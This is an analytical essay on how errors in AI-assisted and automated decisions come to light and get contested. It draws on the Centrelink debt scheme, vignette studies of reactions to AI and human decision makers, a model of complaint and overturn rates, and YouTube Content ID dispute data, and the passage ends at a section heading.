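# Who notices and contests errors when decisions are routed through AI

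## How a wrong decision comes to light

Governments and companies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or medical treatment. When people made these decisions alone, some of their mistakes came to light because an applicant complained, a caseworker noticed something odd in a file, or a lawyer saw the same fault in several clients' cases. Moving the decision to software can change both the number of mistakes and the chance that someone notices and challenges them, and the two don't necessarily rise or fall together.

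An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person without a human judging the case. In an AI-assisted decision, a human signs but relies on a score, recommendation or draft from an AI system. A caseworker who signs an AI-assisted decision has the file open and could in principle notice an error and disagree with the score, whereas nobody may look at an automated decision until the affected person objects. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions, but only those that rest solely on automated processing, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller explain in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). An employer who has a manager sign every rejection can therefore argue that the right does not apply, even if the manager always follows the score.

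Organisations easily mistake a low number of complaints for a low number of errors. In January 2017 Christian Porter, Australia's social services minister, defended a new debt recovery system at Centrelink, the country's welfare agency. The system compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with tax office records, and Centrelink wrote to them about any discrepancy. In an exchange with reporters, transcribed as *Centrelink Debt*, Porter cited 276 complaints from 169,000 completed reviews, a rate of 0.16%, and called this an "overwhelming success". The New Daily's *Government defends controversial Centrelink debt system as complaints continue* (2017) reported the remark alongside continuing claims that people were having to repay money they did not owe.

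Porter's other figures don't fit that reading well. About 80% of the reviews ended in a debt. In the other 20%, about 33,800 reviews, people generally explained the discrepancy online. At most 276 of these cases can appear in the complaint count, so the count left out nearly every case in which someone had corrected the computer. SBS reported that Porter declined to say how many people were challenging the letters. Another minister, Alan Tudge, soon gave a different figure, reported in The New Daily's *Centrelink debt system a ‘success’* (2017). He said 1.6% of people with a debt notice had asked for a formal review, about the same as under the earlier manual system. That is ten times Porter's rate for the same scheme in the same month. The rate of review requests could also have stayed the same if errors had risen while people had become less likely to challenge each one.

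### From mistake to correction

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes how an injury turns into a legal dispute through naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising an experience as harmful, blaming is holding someone else responsible and believing that something could be done about it, and claiming is asking that party for a remedy. In one of the paper's examples, shipyard workers who had fitted insulation for a decade used to regard breathlessness as a normal part of the job. Asbestosis, a lung disease, became a basis for compensation claims only once they saw their condition as a problem. According to the paper, few harmful experiences become disputes, and most drop out at the early stages.

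When a decision is about a person, the sequence can be divided into smaller steps. The person has to learn of the decision and see that it is wrong (naming), hold someone responsible (blaming), and then know how to contest it, think it worth pursuing and file a claim (claiming). A reviewer then has to believe the claim. An AI system can change the likelihood of each step, often raising it in some ways and lowering it in others.

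People may not learn that a decision has been made. Lyons and colleagues cite reports that US states using algorithms had failed to tell people that a decision existed. People may also hear of a decision without realising that software had a part in it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* reports that 93% of the adults surveyed knew of driverless cars, but only 24% knew that lenders use AI to judge loan eligibility and 18% that AI plays a part in welfare assessments. Harris (2026), chief operating officer of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, observed in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that complaints about financial firms' use of AI "remain low" while adoption grows rapidly. Low public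 awareness makes this hard to interpret, because the firms' systems may work well or their customers may not know there is an AI system to complain about. However, software also makes it easy to notify people repeatedly. Centrelink, for example, sent a letter, a follow-up and then a third letter.

To see that a decision is wrong, people need some idea of how it was made. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical method and ended some contracts based on the ratings. The company behind the method treated its code and methodology as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this violated their right to due process, because they could not meaningfully challenge the decisions without that information.

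In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the standard kinds of model explanation do not give people proper grounds to contest a decision. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This odd result suggests that the model errs on some cases like hers, but it does not show that the model erred on hers. Three kinds of evidence would give her proper grounds: a wrong entry in her data whose correction would change the outcome, a relevant fact the lender omitted that would overturn the decision, or a set of equally well-supported models that disagree about her case. If the organisation discloses the data, an affected person can often find a wrong entry alone, because she knows her own income better than the lender does. But nobody outside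 the organisation can easily produce the set of disagreeing models.

Freiesleben and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "wrong". A decision can be wrong about the facts, as when a school punishes an innocent student for cheating. It can also be wrong about what the evidence warranted, as when a lender rejects someone whose true data put her on the safe side of the lender's own risk threshold. The student knows at once that the school has made a mistake, but the borrower may never find out that the lender has.

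How people assign blame depends on who they think is behind the decision. Felstiner and colleagues note that people are less likely to voice a grievance when they blame themselves, and more likely to when someone seems to have caused the harm on purpose. Software gives them less reason to see intent. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, found that people were also less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. By contrast, *Algorithmic Discrimination in Public Service Provision* (2025) found that citizens held public bodies to the same standard in both cases. They did hold public bodies less responsible when an outside developer had built the algorithm, so an agency that buys its system may still escape some blame. Neither result measures complaints, and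 people who judge an organisation guilty may not contest their own case.

Some people don't contest a decision because they don't know how or where to complain. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision about their content. Some did not know how to appeal, and others expected no response. Human decision-makers can also leave people unaware of where to complain. According to Legal Futures' *Ombudsman sees good and bad signs in lower-than-expected level of complaints*, the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, received about half the cases it had planned for in its first year. Its chief ombudsman offered two explanations: lawyers were getting better at handling complaints, and they were failing to tell clients that the ombudsman existed. Chatbots can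 now help people find where to complain. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, tried some popular ones and found that they named the right body and offered to draft the complaint.

AI advice can also affect whether people think a complaint is worth the trouble. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports on a survey of 2,196 adults commissioned by the Legal Ombudsman. Among people who had used AI to help them decide whether to complain about a regulated service, 47% said it had swayed them against complaining and 32% said it had swayed them towards it. The ombudsman could not tell whether the advice was any good. Among people who made or considered a complaint, 70% of under-35s used AI, compared with 16% of over-55s. The prospect of a purely automated process may also put people off slightly. In an experiment with job seekers, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026)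 found that participants valued a right of appeal about 2.5 percentage points more when a human was already involved than when AI decided alone. This small difference loses statistical significance under a different standard model.

Filing has become much easier. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources said AI had caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Some German social courts, for instance, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their method cannot establish cause. The text of complaints is better evidence that people are using AI to write them. Rosenbaum cites an estimate that 18% of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed signs of AI writing,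 and *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) draws on 687,241 complaints to that agency between January 2022 and August 2024.

The same tools can make a claim harder to believe. Harris describes submissions that cite invented laws and past decisions and, in extreme cases, a professional representative answering a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Caseworkers have to check all of it, and a sound point can get lost. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a reviewer that is itself a program would simply reach the same result again. Even a successful complaint may correct only one file. The Ombudsman in the Australian state of New South Wales found that 85% of organisations reported collecting data on complaints, while only 61% analysed the data and passed it to their executives.

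### Who else can notice

An affected person usually sees only one decision. If a system wrongly flags immigrants more often than other people, an immigrant can't tell that from a single letter. Lyons and colleagues point out that appeals allow a review of the individual decision but may leave a bias in the algorithm undiscovered, and that an auditor or an ombudsman has a better chance of finding it.

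Staff such as caseworkers and nurses can also notice errors. They handle many cases, know what a normal one looks like, and can report a suspected mistake without waiting for the affected person to act. Automation can remove them from the process. According to The New Daily, Centrelink removed human oversight from a flawed data-matching system dating from 2011 and sharply increased the number of people the system targeted.

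Lawyers, unions and advocacy groups also see many cases and can pool them, as the Houston teachers' union did. They also screen out some cases. Felstiner and colleagues cite research on consumer disputes in which lawyers typically talked clients out of their grievances, sometimes because they feared offending potential business clients. Journalists can reach people who had never thought of complaining. After a Chicago television programme featured a woman who had won damages for being strip-searched during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories.

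Regulators can act on a modest number of complaints by treating them as a reason to look further. A week after Porter's remarks, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink complaints* (2017) announced that the office had received complaints about the data matching and had opened an investigation on its own initiative. Sometimes outside criticism is enough to stop a system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a city's welfare system that disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. Criticism from advocacy groups, legal scholars and researchers led the city to suspend the system.

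Software faults repeat, which helps observers notice them. A rule that misreads irregular income will do so in every file, whereas caseworkers will probably each make different mistakes. One well-documented case can therefore expose thousands of others, provided somebody recognises that a rule caused the error.

### The arithmetic of complaints

Complaint figures mix three quantities. Let *e* be the error rate, *c* the chance that someone contests a wrong decision, and *d* the chance that someone contests a right one. The contest rate, meaning the share of all decisions that people contest, is then

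*ec* + (1 − *e*)*d*.

If reviewers are always right, they overturn every contested decision that was wrong and no others. The overturn rate, the share of contested decisions that change on review, is therefore *ec* divided by the contest rate.

In a hypothetical example, two offices each make 100,000 decisions. The human office has *e* = 5%, *c* = 20% and *d* = 1%. The automated office has *e* = 10%, *c* = 5% and *d* = 0.5%.

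| | Human office | Automated office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions that people contest | 1,000 | 500 |
| Right decisions that people contest | 950 | 450 |
| All complaints | 1,950 | 950 |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 53% |
| Wrong decisions that nobody contests | 4,000 | 9,500 |

The automated office makes twice as many errors but receives about half as many complaints, and its overturn rate is almost the same. A manager who saw only the complaint figures would conclude that automation had improved matters.

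The overturn rate barely changes because two changes cancel. The ratio of overturned to upheld decisions equals *e*/(1 − *e*) multiplied by *c*/*d*. The first factor is roughly twice as large in the automated office as in the human one (1/9 rather than 1/19), and the second is half as large (10 rather than 20). The overturn rate can also change when accuracy does not. Suppose chatbots led twice as many people with correct decisions to complain to the human office, so that *d* rose to 2%, and changed nothing else. Complaints would rise to 2,900 and the overturn rate would fall to 34%, with the same 5,000 errors as before.

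Moderate drops at each step can produce a large fall in *c*, because the rates multiply. If 77% of the people who reached each of the six steps up to filing got through it, about 21% of those with a wrong decision would end up contesting it. At 60% per step, fewer than 5% would.

The rate at which people contest decisions can change without anyone knowing why. The Legal Ombudsman received 14,259 new complaints in 2025/26, 37% more than the year before, according to CILEx Regulation's *Complaints on the rise*. Two other regulators of lawyers also saw sharp increases, and Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* reports that none of the three could identify the reason. Rates also differ between groups. Wired-Gov reports that people who arrange their own social care make up an estimated 23% of care users but bring disproportionately few complaints to the social care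 ombudsman. This does not necessarily mean that they receive better care.

An organisation can observe the contest rate and the overturn rate, but these two numbers are not enough to determine the three unknowns. Their product, *ec*, is a lower bound on the error rate, which is 1% in the human office and 0.5% in the automated one. In this example, the automated office has the lower bound of the two but the higher error rate. A closer estimate has to include the errors that nobody contests, and asking people about their grievances will not find them all. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, an early comment on the work of Felstiner and colleagues, warned that many injuries that people never perceive "simply have no hope of being recorded".

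### The comparison that would answer the question

A clean test would randomly assign cases from one pool to a human or an AI system. Everyone would receive the same form of notice, the same reasons as far as possible, and the same right of appeal. Independent reviewers would then check every decision, contested or not, without knowing whether a human or an AI system had made it. Once all the errors were known, researchers could compute *e*, *c* and *d* for each group and record whether the affected person, a member of staff or somebody outside first raised each error. A third group with AI-assisted decisions would show whether human sign-off restores any of the error-spotting lost under full automation.

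If people contested fewer AI errors, random assignment would still not show whether this was because they knew an AI system had decided or because AI makes kinds of errors that are harder to notice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the decision the same and vary only what people believe about its source.

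## Experiments that compare identical decisions by people and by AI

Researchers usually make this comparison with vignettes, which are short written cases. All participants read about the same decision, such as the rejection of a job applicant, but a random half are told that a manager made it and the other half that an AI system did. If the two groups answer differently, the likely reason is what they believe about the decision maker. Vignettes leave out much of what happens between an error and its correction, because participants already know that a decision exists and who made it. They are better suited to measuring whether people think a decision is unfair and what they say they would do about it.

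The results seem to conflict. In a large US survey, people judged AI decisions unfair far more often than human ones. In a series of experiments about workplace decisions, people who received unfavorable decisions thought an AI system was fairer than a manager. In a third set of studies, people felt less outrage at sexist hiring by an algorithm than by a person.

### Legal action after an unfair decision

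In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave two scenarios to 5,000 people, a sample designed to resemble the US population. In the first, a well-qualified job applicant submits a résumé, does a video interview and is rejected. Depending on the version, either an AI algorithm or the organisation's human resources (HR) staff assess the application. The scenario doesn't indicate a mistake, since good candidates often lose out for legitimate reasons. In the second, a state agency refuses unemployment benefit to someone who is entitled to it, because an algorithm or an official has flagged the claim as possible fraud. The researchers randomised the decision maker separately for each scenario, and everyone read the hiring case first.

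Respondents judged AI much more harshly. In the hiring case, 65.3% of those who read about an algorithm called the process unfair or somewhat unfair, compared with 23.4% of those who read about HR staff. In the benefits case, the figures were 70.0% and 41.5%. So most people did not call the process unfair even when human officials had plainly made the wrong decision. Treyger and colleagues suggest that people may allow officials some mistakes but treat an algorithm's mistake as evidence that the process is flawed. The order of the scenarios inflated the benefits gap somewhat. Among people who had just read about an AI rejecting the job applicant, 74% called the AI benefits decision unfair, compared with 65% of those who had read about HR staff, but even the lower figure is far above the 41.5% for human officials.

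The researchers then asked respondents to imagine that the same thing had happened to them and rate how likely they would be to take each of four actions. The table covers only respondents who had called the process unfair and gives the share who said they were likely to take each action.

| Case and decision maker | People who saw unfairness | Would complain or appeal | Would sue | Would join a class action | Would do nothing |
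|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, AI | 1,593 | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% | 56.5% |
| Hiring, HR staff | 600 | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Benefits, AI | 1,842 | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% | 23.8% |
| Benefits, officials | 983 | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% | 32.6% |

The percentages in each row total more than 100% because people rated each option separately, and some said they were likely both to do nothing and to act. In the hiring case, only the difference for class actions is statistically significant. In the benefits case, the AI group was significantly more likely to complain or join a class action and less likely to do nothing. Treyger and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that AI discourages people from seeking redress, and that people may be slightly more willing to seek it.

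However, these percentages cover only respondents who thought the process was unfair, although the survey's wording suggests that everyone answered the legal questions. Far more people thought the process was unfair in the AI versions, so the table understates the difference between the AI and human versions. In the benefits case, 61% of all the people who read the AI version both called the process unfair and said they would probably complain (70.0% × 87.2%), compared with 33% for the human version. In the hiring case, the shares were 32% for the AI version and 11% for the human version.

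These are minimum figures, because someone can think a process is fair and still appeal, especially when it has wrongly cost them money. If half of the people who did not see unfairness in the benefits case had also complained, whoever made the decision, the totals would be 76% for AI and 62% for human officials. The gap would disappear only if nearly all of them complained. In the hiring case, it would disappear if about half of those who did not see unfairness complained, but that rate seems too high, since only 46% to 49% of the people who did see unfairness said they would complain.

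Restricting the table to people who saw unfairness also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. The 600 people who objected to the HR staff were less than a quarter of their group, and they may have been unusually quick to take offence. The 1,593 who objected to the algorithm must include many who would not have objected to the same rejection from a manager. If these people are also less willing to take legal action, they lower the AI percentages, and the real effect of AI on willingness to act could be larger than it appears in the table.

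Treyger and colleagues also asked people who saw unfairness but would do nothing about it to give their reasons. They considered the numbers too small to yield meaningful insights, and only one difference between AI and human decisions was significant: in the hiring case, 44% of the AI group thought the odds of success were low, against 61% of the human group. People cited not knowing whom to hold responsible, a common worry about algorithms, slightly less often for AI than for human decisions (24% against 30% in the hiring case, and 15% against 27% in the benefits case). They more often said that there was no legal basis for challenging the AI decision (36% against 26% in the hiring case, and 18% against 7% in the benefits case). By far the most common reason for not contesting the job rejection, given by over 80% of both groups, was that it was not serious enough.

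### Accepting a decision that goes against you

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, got nearly the opposite result on fairness. In all six of their experiments (2,794 participants in total), the participant was the person the decision was about. In the first, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over who deserved a job offer and credit for a project. Either an HR manager with ten years of experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Participants rated the decision maker's fairness on a seven-point scale.

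Participants rated the manager and the AI system about equally when the decision went in their favour, but rated the AI system 0.72 points higher when it went against them. A second experiment with 421 US participants used a bonus instead of a job offer and found a gap of 0.53 points. The outcome affected ratings much more than who made the decision. Losing the bonus lowered the manager's rating by 2.35 points and the AI system's by about 1.5.

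The next two experiments, with 248 participants in the US and 638 from elsewhere, tested decisions about punishment. In the scenario, the participant has caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift, and the company lets them off, suspends them for three months or dismisses them. Participants saw the AI's decision as fairer than a person's only when they were dismissed, and this greater perceived fairness was associated with greater acceptance of the decision and more commitment to the company.

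The evidence on acceptance is less direct than the evidence on fairness. Choi and Chao report an indirect effect, in which AI raised the fairness ratings and people who gave higher ratings were more willing to accept the decision. They randomised the decision maker but not the fairness ratings, so the link between fairness and acceptance is a correlation. Someone easygoing about losing a bonus might both rate the decision maker as fair and accept the result.

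### Outrage at discrimination

Bigman and colleagues asked specifically about discrimination. In most of their eight studies, participants read about a technology company that hires almost no women. An audit has traced this to the first stage of hiring, where either an algorithm or an HR specialist rates each application from one to five stars and systematically marks women down. A committee then chooses from the top-rated applicants. The participants are bystanders, and the text states outright that discrimination has taken place.

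In the main test, with 770 participants, outrage averaged 61 on a 100-point scale when the algorithm had marked women down and 73 when the HR specialist had. An initial sample of 240 had shown no significant difference, so the researchers preregistered a plan to recruit more people. Five further experiments found the same pattern, though the effect was small in one with about 1,500 people in the UK. The researchers attributed the difference to perceived motive, because participants were less likely to believe that the algorithm was prejudiced. After controlling for this belief, the remaining difference in outrage was not significant.

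People were less forgiving of the company that used the algorithm. In another study, researchers measured outrage at the company before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Before, outrage averaged 24 for a company that screened applicants with an algorithm and 11 for one that used an HR specialist. Afterwards, the averages were 65 and 60, and the difference was no longer significant. Outrage rose less in the algorithm group, but that group was already angrier before the news. When participants in a different study compared two companies side by side, they judged the one with the discriminating algorithm a little less negatively. They also gave less credit to a company whose algorithm had improved the balance between men and women.

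The finding on legal liability comes from 225 men in the US and Canada. They rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 67 when the HR specialist had. But the lawsuit in the scenario alleged intentional discrimination, and participants read that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice. Someone who applies this test and doubts that software can be prejudiced will find the company less liable. Treyger and colleagues expect judges and juries to be harsher on algorithms than on people. The finding and this expectation could both be right if using an algorithm makes a claim less likely to succeed when it depends on intent and more likely to succeed when it depends on inaccuracy.

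### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict may come from how the researchers defined "fair". Treyger and colleagues asked how fair the decision-making process was. Choi and Chao asked whether the decision maker was fair, impartial and free from bias, so two of their three questions were about impartiality, which people tend to regard as a strength of AI. When Treyger and colleagues asked respondents to compare humans and AI in general, 66% said humans were more accurate and 18% said AI was, but 59% said AI was less biased and 23% said humans were. The same person could therefore call an AI system impartial in one experiment and its process unfair in the other.

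Answers in general opinion surveys also vary with the question. A 2018 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Treyger and colleagues, found that 57% of Americans thought it unfair to screen résumés automatically. In a 2022 Pew survey cited by Choi and Chao, 54% of people who saw racial and ethnic discrimination as a problem in hiring and performance reviews thought AI would make things fairer, while 13% thought it would make them worse.

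If this is right, people should rate AI poorly when they suspect a mistake and well when they suspect a grudge. The scenarios roughly fit, since the benefits case is a plain error, while a dispute between two colleagues that a manager decides invites suspicions of favouritism. In the hiring case, among respondents who thought the process unfair, 63% agreed that the AI might be biased against certain groups and 73% agreed that the HR staff might be. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it again compares most of one group with a small minority of the other. Across all respondents, slightly more suspected bias in the AI than in the HR staff (55% to 53%), and the benefits case showed no significant difference.

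A better test is to change how biased people think the AI is. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that a company known for treating women badly had written the discriminating algorithm. Outrage rose to 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human discriminator. It fell to 4.96 when participants were told that the company was run by women and known for equal pay. A further study described the algorithm in human terms, as something with tastes and opinions. Participants saw it as more prejudiced than a plain computational tool but were no more outraged, so perceived prejudice can't be all that matters.

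Choi and Chao's last experiment, with 1,092 participants who all failed to get a bonus, compared an HR manager, an AI system, and an AI system with a warning that algorithms can learn to copy biased human decisions. They conclude that the warning removed the AI's advantage over the manager, but it seems to have removed only about half. Their coding compares each group with the average of all three, so the result for the warned group is identical (0.01 points, *p* = 0.86) whether the paper presents it as a comparison with the manager or with the AI without a warning. The coefficients actually put the AI about 0.29 points above the manager without the warning and about 0.16 points above with it. Choi and Chao acknowledge that an AI system with known biases may fall somewhere between the other two.

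Another difference between the studies, whether participants were judging decisions about themselves, does not explain the main conflict. Bigman and colleagues' participants were bystanders and were more lenient towards algorithms than towards people, while Treyger and colleagues' respondents, who were also bystanders when they rated fairness, were harsher. Choi and Chao's participants were all subject to the decisions, and they too were more lenient towards algorithms. Belonging to the affected group may still make people less lenient. In the large UK experiment on sexist hiring, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, while the difference among women was smaller and just short of significance. The researchers had not planned this comparison and call for more work on it.

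People's reactions might also depend on whether they stand to gain or to lose. Choi and Chao discuss research by Yalcin and colleagues (2022) on people applying for something new. Successful applicants reacted better when a human had accepted them than when an algorithm had, but this preference did not hold among rejected applicants. Choi and Chao's own participants already worked for the company and could lose money or standing, and for them the decision maker mattered only when the outcome was bad. Choi and Chao suggest that people pay attention to who decided when they win something new or lose something they have. The US hiring scenario is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The applicant fails to gain something, so the decision maker should have made little difference, but the gap was 42 percentage points.

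The descriptions of the AI systems differed too. Choi and Chao's system draws on ten years of similar cases, the employee's past behaviour and company policy, which sounds thorough. The hiring algorithm in the US survey rates friendliness and politeness from a video interview, a use of AI that was already controversial. Opinions also shifted within a single sitting. Among respondents who read two stories about AI, 78% said that humans make more accurate decisions, compared with 56% of those who read none. If an experiment puts people off AI in its first few minutes, their answers may be a poor guide to how they would react to a decision letter from an agency they have dealt with for years.

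### Stated intentions and actual complaints

None of these experiments recorded a real complaint. Among people who saw a benefits decision as unfair, 80% to 87% said they would probably appeal, but they didn't have to pay a fee, meet a deadline or fill in a form. The scenario had also told them that the claimant was eligible. The Australian government said in 2017 that 1.6% of people with a Centrelink debt notice had asked for a formal review. That figure isn't directly comparable because it includes people whose debts were correct, but the difference is large enough to make the survey answers a poor forecast of how many people will appeal. The gap between the AI and human groups might be more reliable than the percentages themselves, if people exaggerate by similar amounts in both.

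Choi and Chao came closest to measuring behaviour. They had 218 students click on dots that appeared on a screen, and told them that either an AI or a research assistant would judge their practice round. Every student was then told, whatever their score, that it was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds. Students rated the AI as fairer, mostly because they saw it as unemotional, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round. This shows an effect on effort, but the experiment did not measure contesting directly because students had no way to dispute the verdict.

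In Bigman and colleagues' study of 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, participants were less outraged by an algorithm that discriminated than by an HR specialist who did, and the difference was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. But participants who judged the algorithm and those who judged the specialist did not differ significantly in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. Organisations that use AI may therefore face less anger but similar demands for a remedy, though a sample of this size could miss a modest difference.

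People can also respond to unfair treatment without telling anyone, in which case complaint figures miss them. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, asked participants to imagine that a restaurant's AI agent had discriminated against them and that the restaurant then undercharged them. These participants were more willing to keep quiet about the billing error than people who had not imagined discrimination. The experiment had no version with a human discriminator, so it cannot show whether AI makes this retaliation more likely.

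If the US survey answers carry over to real decisions, AI would draw more complaints, but they would not necessarily be better founded. In the benefits case, where the decision was clearly wrong, the share of all respondents who saw unfairness and would probably complain was 1.8 times as high for AI as for humans. In the hiring case, where nothing showed a mistake, it was 2.9 times as high. The cases differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. But if suspicion of AI increases complaints about sound decisions by a larger factor than complaints about wrong ones, the overturn rate will fall with no change in the accuracy of the decisions, as in the earlier example where chatbots prompted more complaints about correct decisions.

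The three research groups also didn't test cases where a person reviews an AI's individual decisions, though many real decisions are now made this way. The US survey and Choi and Chao's experiments compare a human acting alone with an AI acting alone. In Bigman and colleagues' work, either an algorithm or an HR specialist screens applicants for a human committee, but no version has a person reviewing the algorithm's ratings one by one. Choi and Chao list joint decisions as a question for future research. They suggest that a human signature might make an AI decision seem fairer by adding a personal touch, or less fair by weakening the AI's reputation for impartiality.

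## Appeals against automated moderation on YouTube and in the EU

YouTube's copyright transparency report shows how often uploaders dispute automated copyright claims and claims people make by hand. Unlike the vignette experiments, it records real disputes. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of automated claims and 0.97% of manual ones. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives rates of 0.54% and 1.13% for 2024. Uploaders therefore disputed manual claims at about twice the rate of automated ones, whereas respondents in the US survey by Treyger and colleagues were more willing to complain about AI than about people.

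The two kinds of claim arise from different videos, and the way YouTube settles disputes makes the outcomes hard to interpret, so the gap may not mean that automation discourages people from objecting.

### How Content ID makes a claim

Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos. Rights holders such as film studios and record labels supply reference files of their works. YouTube turns each file into a digital "fingerprint" and scans uploads for matches. When it finds a match, Content ID makes a claim automatically.

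The rights holder decides in advance what a claim will do. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, a claim can block the video, place advertising on it (sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader) or track how many people watch it. YouTube emails the uploader about the claim, so most uploaders have a chance to learn of the decision.

YouTube restricts access to Content ID because mistakes spread quickly. In 2025, only 4,454 rights holders used it, but they accounted for 2.5 billion claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. In a case YouTube describes, a news channel submitted public domain footage of a NASA Mars rover as a reference file, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's. All the claims that followed from this human mistake would count as automated.

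Some rights holders can also make a manual claim when the software has missed something. YouTube says such misses happen because uploaders disguise the material, for example by mirroring the picture or changing the pitch, or use it only briefly. Claimants have to mark where the material appears, and can lose access to the manual claiming tool if they repeatedly mark the wrong place. In the second half of 2023 there were 3.7 million manual claims and just over a billion automated ones.

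### What an uploader risks by disputing

An uploader who disputes a Content ID claim has to persuade the claimant, because YouTube does not mediate. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant can release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the claimant does nothing for 30 days, the claim expires. If the claimant files a valid removal request, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike. Strikes can expire after 90 days, according to YouTube's *Tips for copyright removals*.

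If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader may be able to appeal. The appeal also goes to the claimant, who now has seven days to respond. A claimant who rejects the appeal can request the video's removal, and a valid request again leads to a strike. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* says some uploaders whose videos have been blocked can skip the dispute and begin with an appeal. This gets them an answer sooner but also takes them straight to the stage where a rejection can lead to a strike.

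After YouTube removes a video, the uploader can file a formal objection called a counter notification. The claimant has ten US business days to show that it has taken legal action. If it doesn't, YouTube may put the video back, according to YouTube's *About copyright removal requests*.

In 2025, YouTube uploaders disputed 12.8 million copyright claims and won 67.4% of those disputes, TorrentFreak reports. Those who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims, or about one for every 1,200 disputes, reached the point where the rights holder had to sue or leave the video up. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

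These odds should encourage uploaders, but someone with a single video may care more about the worst outcome than the likely one. Weinberg (2020) describes copyright claims against a video from a centre at New York University's law school. The centre believed its use of the material was fair use, which US law permits without a licence, but could not work out how disputing the claims might affect its account. It contacted YouTube privately and never got a clear answer, though some weeks later it learned the claims were gone. Most users have no private contact at YouTube, and Weinberg thinks they would have to decide whether a fair use argument was worth "gambling their entire YouTube account".

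### Why uploaders dispute manual claims more often

YouTube attributes the low dispute rate for automated claims to years of work on its matching software. If so, the rate is low because the claims are accurate, but YouTube has an interest in this explanation. When it published its first copyright report, in 2021, the US digital rights group EFF welcomed the figures but objected to the "spin", which it thought was meant mainly to reassure film studios and record labels.

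But the gap would probably exist even if uploaders didn't care whether a person or a program had made the claim. Manual claims cover what the matching software missed, including very brief uses. A critic who shows four seconds of a film has a better fair use argument, and so more reason to dispute a claim, than someone who uploads a whole song. Uploaders who disguised their material on purpose may be less likely to dispute, since they know what they did. YouTube doesn't say how many manual claims fall into each group.

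Whether uploaders dispute a claim also depends on what they stand to lose. In 2025, rights holders chose to run advertising on the video in over 90% of Content ID claims. If the video was not earning money anyway, the uploader loses little, and many people will ignore even a claim they think is wrong. Uploaders have more reason to dispute manual claims if rights holders save those for popular videos or for material they want blocked.

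A third way to claim copyright on YouTube is a web form that any copyright owner can use to request a video's removal. In 2025, uploaders appealed 9.9% of these removals, about 19 times the rate at which they disputed Content ID claims. Uploaders lose the video and receive a strike, so they have more to gain by objecting. The form also attracts more abuse, and YouTube's reviewers judged that over 6% of requests were probably based on a false claim of ownership. Both the higher stakes and the additional errors would raise the appeal rate, regardless of how uploaders view automated decisions.

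Separate success rates for automated and manual claims would help show whether the higher dispute rate reflects more mistakes. The overall success rate can't show this, because almost all disputes are over automated claims. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed about 4.2 million automated claims and 36,000 manual ones, so winning or losing every manual dispute would have changed the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

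Even separate success rates for automated and manual claims would not show which are more accurate. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a dispute is resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or misses the deadline, and for the claimant if they uphold the claim or ask for the video's removal. A record label that receives thousands of disputes may let many lapse without reviewing them, whereas someone who searched for a video and claimed it by hand is perhaps more likely to respond. Uploaders could then win more disputes over automated claims even if those claims were more accurate.

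### Wrong claims that nobody disputes

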